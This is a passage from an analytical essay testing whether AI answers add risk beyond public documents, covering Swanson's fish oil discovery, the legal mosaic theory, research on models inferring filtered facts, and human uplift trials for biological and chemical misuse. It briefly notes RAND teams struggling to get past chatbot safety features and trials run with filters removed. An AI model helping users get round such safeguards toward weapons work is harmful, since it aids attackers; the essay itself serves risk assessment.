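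Swanson compared 25 articles about fish oil and blood with 34 about blood and Raynaud's in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (1987). Almost none of the articles in either group cited any in the other. The subject terms that librarians use to index papers did not indicate a connection either, and Swanson had found it by trial and error.

Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the general pattern in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. One group of papers shows that A affects B, another shows that B affects C, and no one has noted in print that A might affect C. They attribute these gaps to specialization, since each researcher keeps up with one small field. The number of possible connections between fields also grows much faster than the number of fields. A thousand fields form 499,500 pairs, and two thousand form almost two million.

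Before Swanson wrote down his conclusion, premise 1 of the public-availability claim, that everything in the answer is in documents outside the model, was already true. If a chatbot had suggested fish oil in 1985, its developer could have produced a stack of journal articles that together implied the answer. But a patient who looked up treatments for Raynaud's in a library would not have found it. The conclusion was available only to someone who happened to read both groups of papers and notice the connection, so in practice its availability depended on premise 3, that the person could put the documents together.

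The articles also didn't give a complete answer. Swanson and Smalheiser stress that such chains suggest connections worth investigating but don't prove them. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) then reported a trial at Albany Medical College in which 32 patients took either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before an attack in the cold had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. In this small trial, the benefit appeared only in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, a limit that Swanson's articles had not identified. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge*, welcomed an early report of the trial as support for the method.

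In another of Swanson and Smalheiser's seven examples, a chain conflicts with other evidence. Studies of patients suggested that the drug indomethacin might protect against Alzheimer's disease, but indirect links through other papers suggested that it could make some patients' thinking worse.

### Secrets made of unclassified parts

US government officials face a similar problem when every item in a file is unclassified but the file as a whole seems sensitive. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets them classify the compilation if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for secrecy and is not "otherwise revealed in the individual items". The fish oil connection would have passed this last test, because no single article revealed it. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not apply to a chatbot's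 answer.

*Classification of Compilations of Information*, a 1992 article that discusses an earlier order, gives the case against classifying compilations of public items, which is that an adversary can collect the same items, so classifying the collection costs money and protects nothing. The article makes an exception for compilations to which an expert has added something. A clerk could draw up a table of highway distances between cities from public maps, but choosing the reliable figures for a scientific handbook takes expertise. A chatbot can do the clerk's kind of work, such as listing every glue that people use on harmoniums, and also the expert's, such as correctly picking the one that a restorer can later remove.

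One of the article's arguments is that releasing many unclassified items together does no damage because releasing each one does none. This assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item. The fish oil papers show why it may not be, since a Raynaud's patient could not have learned from either group of papers alone that fish oil might help.

The article's answer is that if harmless-looking items combine into a secret, officials should have classified at least one of them earlier. When officials decide whether to release something, they are supposed to imagine a highly qualified reader who knows everything already released on the subject, which is a demanding standard. By the same reasoning, an AI developer who wanted to keep a model from suggesting fish oil for Raynaud's would have to foresee the connection and filter out papers about blood viscosity.

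It is also hard to say when a collection of harmless items becomes secret. The article describes a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret, which leaves open whether a list of 23, or 499, would be secret. A real dispute of this kind reached the courts in 1982, after a reporter asked for readiness ratings for the US Army's 168 major combat units. Under Army rules, a single unit's ratings were unclassified. The trial judge ordered the release of the requested ratings, noting that different people could ask for one unit each, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

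Lawyers call the general argument the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of some institutions that took part in MKULTRA, its secret research on "brainwashing". An observer who knew the field could often work out from an institution's name which scientists were involved. The justices said courts should defer to the agency's director, who, unlike judges, knows "the whole picture".

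David Pozen, then a law student, criticized this deference in a 2005 article for the *Yale Law Journal*. Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* reproduces the abstract, in which Pozen calls the theory "essentially valid" but says that agencies have applied it in ways nobody can disprove. Pozen said in an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* that the argument could extend to "pretty much anything", since any fact might become dangerous beside some other fact. Pozen thought the worst example was a case in which the government used the theory to close a whole category of deportation hearings without considering them individually. Pozen knew of only one freedom-of-information case that the government had lost with this argument. A reporter wanted statistics on the FBI's use of a type of search warrant, and the judge examined the supposed danger and found it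 unconvincing.

Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, also accepts the theory as a factual claim and says the dispute is about its use as a legal argument. Courts still use the theory. The Department of Justice's summary of *ACLU v. CIA* (2022) quotes an appeals court that compared minor details of intelligence to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle.

Pozen's criticism also applies to claims about AI. If someone says that a chatbot's harmless facts add up to a dangerous whole but won't say what the whole is, nobody can check the claim. A developer's claim that anyone could have assembled the same facts is no easier to refute unless people try to assemble them. The FBI apparently tried something like this. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the bureau's director described a test in 1982, called Operation Mosaic, of how people could combine separately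 released records with each other or with what they already knew. A researcher who later asked for the files had to sue, and the judges found that the FBI had not properly explained why it handed over so little.

### Facts that no training document states

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this kind of inference in language models. The researchers used harmless facts as stand-ins to test whether a model could recover a dangerous fact after its developers had removed every statement of it from the training data.

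In one task, researchers gave five well-known cities made-up names and further trained GPT-3.5 on distances between these and other cities. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 km, which puts the city on a circle around Sydney. A distance to a second city narrows the location to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance usually settles which is right. City 50337 was Paris, but no training example named it. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away and added small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorized.

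After training on about 5,000 examples for each mystery city, the model could often answer questions about which country City 50337 is in or what people eat there, and it beat a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. Other models learned from single coin flips that a coin was biased, or worked out a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs and wrote down its definition. When the researchers instead put up to 200 examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse on every task, but they had not let it write out its reasoning, and doing so would probably have helped.

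The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, though GPT-4 did better on all four tasks on which both were tested. These models are far behind today's, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. The more lasting objection is that thousands of examples about the same few cities, in nearly the same format, are much easier to learn from than a few hints scattered through billions of web pages. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models, for example, did not infer the missing answers from general science.

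Swanson's discovery poses a different problem because it required chaining two facts. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts that could be chained, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models did no better than chance if they had to answer immediately, but they could connect the facts if they wrote out the steps. A model of that generation would therefore have been more likely to connect fish oil with Raynaud's if it wrote out its reasoning. Current models routinely do so, so this limit offers little reassurance about what they can combine.

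Models may also learn which sources to trust. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which training text confirmed what some sources said and contradicted what others said, and models then learned more from the reliable sources. This matters for premise 3 because people who assemble an answer from public documents often have to choose among conflicting versions. In the hydrogen bomb case, Judge Warren thought even a diligent searcher could not have made that choice.

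### Learning from pages that lack the answer

A model can also learn a method from one set of pages and apply it to a question that no page answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used influence functions to trace answers to simple mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line. The most influential documents tended to show how to solve that kind of problem, using a formula or code, and seldom contained the answer. For example, a model can learn how to find the slope of the line through (3, 4) and (5, 10) from a page that works out the slope of a different line, even if nobody has published the answer for this one.

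Documents that stated the answer turned up more often for factual questions. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues tested models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found a document supporting the fact among the 500 highest-ranked in 30% to 55% of cases.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of learning by retraining models. They studied 15 points of grammar, such as why "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct and "noticed herself" is not. For each point, they scored about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by influence and set aside those that directly showed the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the total, and trained a new model.

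Accuracy fell 3 to 44 percentage points further than when they removed 60,000 similar sentences at random, with a median difference of about 12. This held for every point of grammar and for all five models they started from. Removing sentences that shared words with the test questions did less harm. Removing the indirect evidence for one point of grammar lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 percentage points on that point and 0.3 on any other.

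So the models had learned constructions partly from sentences that did not contain them. Many of these sentences had part of the relevant structure, which appeared in them about 4.7 times as often as in random sentences. But the models had only 67 million parameters, and some of the largest drops were on constructions they had never learned well. Sindlinger and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which models failed to generalize from indirect evidence about made-up words. And grammar, unlike a technical fact, is present in almost every sentence of a corpus.

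### Why a ranked list describes these answers poorly

A list of documents ranked by influence or similarity works when a single page contains the fact, but it can hide half of the reasoning behind an answer combined from several sources.

Suppose a corpus has two articles saying that fish oil thins the blood, and only one saying that thinner blood helps people with Raynaud's. A model connects the two claims and suggests fish oil for Raynaud's with a probability of 0.5. If it lacks either claim, the probability is 0.02. The table shows what the model's error, again measured as −ln *p*, would be if the developers retrained it without some of the articles. All the numbers are invented.

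| Articles removed | Probability of "fish oil" | Rise in error |
|---|---|---|
| First fish oil article | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second fish oil article | 0.5 | 0 |
| Raynaud's article | 0.02 | 3.22 |
| Both fish oil articles | 0.02 | 3.22 |

A ranking based on removing one article at a time would put the Raynaud's article first and give the fish oil articles no credit, because either fish oil article can replace the other. An investigator who read only the top result would learn nothing about fish oil.

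With just one fish oil article, adding the separate effects would instead overestimate the combined effect. Removing either article would raise the error by 3.22, so their effects would add up to 6.44. But removing both would also raise it by only 3.22, because the model loses the connection as soon as one is removed.

The influence formula estimates a group's effect by adding up the effects of its members, so it can make both mistakes. Calculating each group's actual effect would avoid them, but there are far too many groups to test. The 3.2 billion documents used to train one OLMo model form about 5 quintillion pairs, and even more groups of three.

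The test by Sindlinger and colleagues assumes that particular training examples carry whatever the model learned. They acknowledge that a model may instead learn something by combining examples, in which case removing a set of them cannot fully isolate it. The grammar experiment suggests a partial way around this, since Dai and colleagues used single-sentence scores to choose a group and then showed that the group mattered. But an investigator who identifies a group of 60,000 sentences still has no source that anyone could look up.

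Text search has a different weakness. A search for "fish oil Raynaud's" would bring up papers on each subject, none of which supports the answer. The word that connects them, "viscosity", is not in the query. Swanson and Smalheiser's program ARROWSMITH finds such words by comparing the titles of papers on two subjects and listing the words that appear in both sets, except for about 5,000 uninformative ones. A person then reads the papers to see whether the connection makes sense.

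Other researchers have since recovered the fish oil connection with more help from computers. *Toward discovery support systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) replicated it with computer-based searches, and *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications* (Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2013) did so semi-automatically. Both teams knew what they were looking for, which makes the work much easier. An investigator checking a model's answer also knows what to look for, and so could find the documents behind the answer and conclude too quickly that anybody would have thought of it.

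### Asking before the answer is public

Researchers can avoid that kind of hindsight by asking about something that nobody has published yet. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), the biologist Kevin Esvelt used a forthcoming report on a biological threat that was not yet widely known. Shortly before the report came out, he asked trained biologists to predict the threat's consequences. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two used only web search, and the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

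But when one of the report's authors questioned the model, it reasoned correctly. A smaller model failed even with the author's help. Esvelt concluded that models might at first need guidance from someone who already knows about a threat, and later might reveal it to experts who don't, or even to people without training.

Because the publication date was known, a correct answer was unlikely to have come from a copy of the report. But two people are far too few for a control group, and an author who knows the answer may give some of it away in the questions. The models also date from 2024. Researchers would need a different secret to repeat the experiment on newer models, because the report is now public and may be in their training data.

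### People can combine sources too

Defenders of the public-availability claim can reply that a determined person can put documents together without a chatbot. Swanson did it with 1980s search tools, and Howard Morland did much the same for his hydrogen bomb article. The Supreme Court has said that foreign intelligence services can gather anything public and have the expertise to draw conclusions from it. The reply is probably right much of the time for a government or a well-funded team of specialists, and a model may only make their work faster.

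It is much weaker for a novice. Morland and Swanson were unusual people, and Swanson searched the literature professionally. Swanson and Smalheiser say that even with ARROWSMITH, recognizing a meaningful connection takes a high level of subject expertise. The two sides would need to compare how long the work takes, how much skill it requires, and how often the result is wrong, both with and without a model.

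Secrecy officials have tried to quantify the first of these. *Classification of Compilations of Information* mentions a guideline from the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the first atomic bombs. Under that guideline, officials considering whether to declassify information treated 15 person-years of work as a substantial effort. The article rejects extending this idea to compilations that take a great deal of labor but no expertise. But saved labor may matter a lot in a misuse risk assessment. If a model does in an afternoon what would take one person months, some people will finish who would otherwise have given up, even if they could have done every step themselves.

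Errors are harder to compare because people mostly publish the combinations that look promising. Swanson and Smalheiser describe seven examples from ten years of work but don't say how many other connections they tried and dropped. Suppose a model proposes 200 connections and 10 are right. A specialist might discard most of the bad ones in a day, but a novice wouldn't know which to test first, and testing the fish oil connection alone took a 17-week trial. If 180 of the 200 were right, the novice could pick almost any of them and would probably be right.

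## What people achieve with a model and with the internet alone

Researchers can measure how much a language model reduces the time and skill a task takes, and the errors people make, by giving two groups the same task and letting only one use the model. The other group, the internet-only control, can use search engines, scientific papers, videos and most of the rest of the web. Uplift is how much better the group with the model does than the control group.

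This comparison directly tests premises 2 and 3 of the public-availability claim, that the person of concern could find and understand the public documents and could combine them as well as the model does. Both groups have the documents but only one has the model, so the two groups should do about equally well if these premises hold. Trials that compare one model with another, such as the 20-novice trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), cannot test these premises because nobody in them works from the web alone.

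The comparison does not test premise 1, that everything in the answer is in documents outside the model. Someone who does better with a model may have learned a fact from it that no public document contains, or may have had a well-known fact explained more clearly. But outsiders can run such a trial on any model they can use, because they don't need access to the training data or a list of the relevant documents.

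### The Nth Country Experiment

The US government tested what people could do with open literature long before chatbots. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from unclassified sources. The laboratory wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could do the same. Its 1967 *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* describes a design that took about three person-years of work and that the laboratory considered credible.

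The experiment supports premises 2 and 3 for people with physics doctorates and years to work on the problem. It had no comparison group, and the physicists produced only a design on paper. They could also describe a test to the laboratory and get back a result, which no library offers. The recent trials of language models mostly involve novices, who have much less training and work for hours or weeks.

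### The first trials with chatbots

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group used only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person answered five questions about stages of a biological attack. Specialists graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model.

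With GPT-4, the average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain each one. The experts may have gained more because they could ask better questions, but they also had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous requests. People with the model were no faster than people without it.

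OpenAI also reviewed participants' searches and found that step-by-step scientific papers were easier to find than it had expected, even on quite dangerous subjects. This is evidence for premise 2, at least for people with some biology training.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that some critics considered OpenAI's statistical correction inappropriate, and that the results would have been significant without it. Such corrections set a stricter standard for each comparison, because when researchers make many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck. Walsh also points out that someone who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so a person who made one mistake could score about the same as a person who knew nothing.

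*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a trial by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, in which 15 teams of three planned imaginary attacks. All the teams had the internet, and some also had one of two chatbots that RAND did not name. Graders found no significant difference between the plans made with and without a chatbot, and judged none of them likely to succeed.

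Partway through the trial, the researchers added a team that was very experienced with language models, because some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. The new team scored almost twice as high as the teams it was compared with. The researchers concluded that a team's makeup seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. Walsh thinks RAND may have overstated its findings in announcing that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the trial tested only planning.

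Both trials used models from 2023, so the results are of little use for judging current models. Researchers have since used stronger models and given people more time.

### Trials at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger differences. The researchers were mostly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. They gave eight sets of difficult biology tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants did all the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The model group could switch between several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group had to use a version of Google search without AI summaries.

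People with models were right a little over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for people with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe the people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

On a test of practical virology questions, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices with the internet 5.1%, and experts with the internet 22.2%. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores for comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models averaged 25.3%.

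In one set of tasks, a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that described the relevant method. The internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, which was not a significant difference. They think the groups scored similarly because participants only had to interpret the right source, not find it. If so, much of the models' advantage on other tasks may have come from finding information, which would count against premise 2 more than premise 3.

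This is only one set of tasks, though, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. Some models also refused to answer. A better test would have given the key document to a random half of the participants on every task.

The other evidence on how the models helped is mixed. Participants most often chose explanations of concepts as the most useful kind of help, followed by finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But when the researchers had a language model analyze the written responses, it found corrections of major errors much more often in the model group, and independent research about equally often in both groups. Correcting errors is closer to premise 3, because people who assemble an answer from public sources have to notice when a source or their own reasoning is wrong.

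Another weakness is the small number of participants. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between using models and using only the internet. This controls for differences in ability, but makes most of the results depend on how those ten people worked.

Anthropic has run its own planning trials before releasing models. Zhang and colleagues say that the gains novices made with Claude 4 models were part of the reason for the extra protections on Claude Opus 4. They also criticize earlier trials of this sort for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. In an earlier Anthropic trial, even the best plan a novice made with a model contained mistakes that would have caused it to fail.

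Anthropic later reported that, among biologists with doctorates, those who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a planning task as those with only the internet. In a 33-person trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with a model earned 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable. If these results are right, premises 2 and 3 can fail even for specialists, who should be able to find and understand the literature.

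### Trials in a laboratory

Someone who has never worked in a laboratory may be unable to use a good written plan. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguish uplift in knowledge from uplift in practical skill. In their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to make a precursor of insulin, a routine procedure that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

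On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a result at least this favorable to the model group would happen about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper gives two different totals for the control group, two and three. Specialists gave hints to anyone who got stuck, which probably helped the control group finish.

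The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. In early tests, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but participants said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on describing how people use models and where they succeed or fail. They think formal statistical tests make little sense here because people vary widely in aptitude and motivation, and the outcome is very hard to measure.

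Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited a much larger group of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which participants worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organizers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

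Everyone had the necessary equipment but received no instructions beyond safety training and a description of the goal. They had to find a procedure, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how the machines operated. Members of the internet group could read discussion forums but could not post questions, and the organizers blocked email and messaging. These restrictions made the comparison cleaner, but outside the study, a beginner who gets stuck can ask a stranger for help.

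The trial had five tasks. The three core ones were growing human cells, assembling DNA, and using both skills to produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The percentages of people who succeeded come from the paper and from Active Site's own summary of the trial.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82 | 78 |
| Growing cells (core) | 69 | 55 |
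| Assembling DNA (core) | 16 | 18 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18 | 12 |
| Measuring RNA | 10 | 7 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Only four people with models and five without completed all the core tasks, so the models gave no measurable advantage on the main outcome. They may have helped with individual tasks. Hong and colleagues combined the results and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also finished growing their cells about six days earlier on average.

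The clearest pattern was in the steps leading up to each result. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the internet-only group on 21 of them, all except the last step of assembling DNA. Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and puts the model group ahead on 16 of 17.

Individual ability also seems to have mattered a lot. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, only about 2% of the internet group would have managed both. But 6.6% completed all three core tasks, which suggests that a few capable people did well at everything. The average for novices may therefore be a poor guide to what the most able ones can do, and they may be the people an assessor worries about.

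The result surprised biology experts and skilled forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of people with models and 12% of people with only the internet would complete the core tasks. As the weeks passed, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

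### Why desk and laboratory results differ

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed this research in September and concluded that models mainly help people with digital tasks. They warn against comparing effect sizes directly, because some researchers grade written answers and others grade physical work. Professional scientists also seem to get less help with physical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, in *Scientific American*, describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers used AI a lot but got less help from it in the laboratory.

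A participant in a desk trial can get full marks by copying a model's correct answer without understanding it. Laboratory participants have to carry out the advice, notice if something goes wrong, and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Hong and colleagues think novices may not recognize a bad answer or know what to ask next. They also suggest that videos teach some skills, such as judging whether cells look healthy, better than text does.

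Laboratory work also gives the control group feedback that a written test does not. If cells die, the person growing them knows something went wrong and can try again. Participants in Active Site's trial had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, so those with only the internet could learn from their failures. This may have narrowed the gap between the groups on some tasks.

A simpler explanation is that the models were often wrong. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a new analysis of the Active Site trial. They read the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where people had failed at assembling DNA.

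Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this on a computer, so a model should have been able to help. In the original data, 60 people in the model group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. This made it look as though most people had good information but lacked the practical skill to use it.

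Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. The other 27 had plans that could not have worked, however skillful the person was. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 12 succeeded (41%), compared with 12 of all 56 (21%).

The 41% may be too high an estimate for the whole group, since people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed anyway. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials, but the new analysis shows that these errors were a bigger part of the problem than the original count indicated.

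Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial might find more uplift. This prediction is untested, but it weakens the Active Site result as evidence for the public-availability claim, because people with only the internet could keep up with users of a model that gives wrong advice and still fall behind users of one that gives correct advice.

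### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The Active Site trial also became part of an argument about tacit knowledge. If beginners fail mainly because they lack practical skill, better information will not help them much, whether or not it is public. This argument is a version of 1a3orn's "blocker principle". It supports premise 4 of the claim, that the model adds no risk worth counting, even if premises 2 and 3 are false.

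SecureBio researchers argue against this in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). They say “tacit knowledge” covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a written procedure reliably in weeks to months. Diagnosing an experimental failure that nobody has documented takes years of experience. They believe the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic skills.

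Their evidence is that many people already have those skills. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including teenagers, take part each year in an international competition to engineer biological systems. But most of these people had teachers and working laboratories, and those who found the work too hard may have dropped out. The numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but they don't measure how often someone working alone would succeed.

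Active Site's results give some support to both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, although experts had expected this to be hard because it depends on technique and visual judgment. However, fewer than one in five people in either group assembled DNA or produced the virus. The SecureBio and RAND analysis suggests that wrong information explains some of those failures, but 17 of the 29 people who had a workable plan still failed.

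Chan and colleagues still consider tacit knowledge a substantial barrier. They also mention a more recent analysis whose researchers disagree and report that current models can accurately guide a user through a hazardous laboratory procedure. Such guidance could reduce the need for experience, but only a physical trial with a safe substitute would show whether novices can follow it.

The dispute matters for tracing because some tacit knowledge does appear in documents. Jia and colleagues distinguish muscle memory, which is hard to put into words, from expert judgment that someone could write down or already has, but that is hard to find. If a model learned such judgment from an obscure forum thread, a trace could confirm premise 1, but premise 2 would still be false for a beginner who would never have found the thread.

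### How large a difference counts

Researchers also need to decide how much uplift is enough to matter. In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the risk consultancy Nemesys Insights proposed rules for this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework defines material uplift as an increase in what a non-expert can do beyond what public tools, such as ordinary web search and open literature, allow.

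Gupta and colleagues divided participants into three groups. The first planned with the internet on one day and then improved the plan with a model on the next. The second planned only with the internet, and the third had a model from the start. Experts graded each stage of the plans without knowing who had used a model. A stage shows material uplift if at least one of its scores passes two tests:

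- The increase must be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.
- It must be at least 10% of the range of the scale, such as 10 percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%.

The score must pass both tests when people make a new plan with the model and also when they improve an old one.

The researchers applied these rules to 527 non-experts using a model that Amazon had not yet released. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then added protections, and the model stayed below the thresholds in a second test.

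Experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction in 19% of the biological plans it helped with and 69% of the chemical ones, but neither subject reached the threshold for material uplift. Good instructions therefore do not necessarily lead to much better plans than people make with the internet alone. An evaluator who read only the model's answers might have considered it dangerous in both subjects.

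The framework's main advantage is that researchers choose the thresholds before they see the results. But the thresholds are debatable. If graders gave plans made with the internet a 1% chance of success and plans made with a model a 9% chance, the ninefold increase would not count as material because it is only 8 percentage points. Requiring improvement in both new and revised plans could also hide a real risk, since an attacker may need help with only one.

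Another weakness in the test of revised plans is that everyone who returned on the second day had the model, so some of their improvement may have come from having more time to think. A fourth group that revised its plans with only the internet would have shown how much. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, nobody carried out the plans, so the graders' estimates of success are educated guesses.

### Uplift without new information

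A trial that finds no uplift is weak evidence that the internet is just as good as a model, because too few people may have taken part to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes in the internet group, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Even if models had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

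People may also use models badly. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, though one might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, many people did worse than the models they consulted. More practice might close these gaps, but the evidence is mixed. People in Active Site's trial who used models more were no better at growing cells.

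A co-author of the trial who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks such trials could underestimate real uplift because users take time to learn and other companies build better tools around a model. The researcher says it is not yet clear whether trials underestimate or overestimate it. They could overestimate it because the organizers supply things a real attacker would have to obtain. Active Site's participants, for example, had a fully equipped laboratory and models with no safety filters. The trial also provides little evidence about teams of experts, who would be harder to recruit and test.

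A higher score for the group with a model can also be misleading. Participants know whether they have a model, which may affect how hard they try. Models also write long answers, and OpenAI warned that people who use only the internet may find a detail and not bother to write it down. Graders would then give the model group more credit for the same knowledge.

The most important alternative explanation is that the model only saved time. If a trial stops after five hours, a person who would have needed eight looks the same as one who would never have succeeded. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the model did more than save time. They recorded people's best answers at regular intervals, and on most tasks the model group kept improving while the internet group's scores hardly changed. But this covers only a few more hours of searching, much less than a determined person could do in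 a year.

Even lasting uplift does not show that the model supplied new information. Suppose 40 people each own an old pendulum clock that stops every few hours. Half have only the internet, and half also have a model. The model prompts its users to check whether the ticks are evenly spaced, and uses their answers to diagnose that the clock isn't level. After a weekend, 16 of the 20 with the model have a working clock, compared with 5 of the 20 without it.

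Investigators then trace the model's answers and find public pages that support every sentence. Premise 1 is true, but the uplift is 55 percentage points. The internet group had the same pages, along with hundreds of others about worn bearings, old oil and weak springs, and most of the group started with the wrong repair. The trace would be the same whether 16 of them had working clocks after another month, which would mean the model saved time, or they gave up, which would mean it made the difference between success and failure.

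Suppose the researchers ask everyone to hang the clock on a crooked wall and keep it running. The model's answer includes the correct fact that a small scratch on the back plate lines up with the pendulum when this type of clock is level. No public page contains this fact, because the model learned it from a repairer's private conversation with a chatbot. A search of public documents finds nothing, so premise 1 is false for this answer. The internet group follows the common advice to tilt the case until the ticks sound even. In each group, 19 of 20 people succeed, so the model's non-public fact gives no uplift.

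## Which baseline the risk is measured against

An uplift trial with an internet-only control measures how much a model helps people beyond what they could do with the web alone. But people can also get help from other models, and some developers say that comparison with those models is now the one that matters. If a rival's chatbot would explain the same thing, they can argue, without citing any document, that the help was already available. A model can therefore look risky when compared with the web alone but harmless when compared with other models.

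### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Much of the current discussion of marginal risk goes back to the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it as the extent to which such models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They adapted a method from computer security and proposed that anyone assessing a risk should take six steps:

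1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
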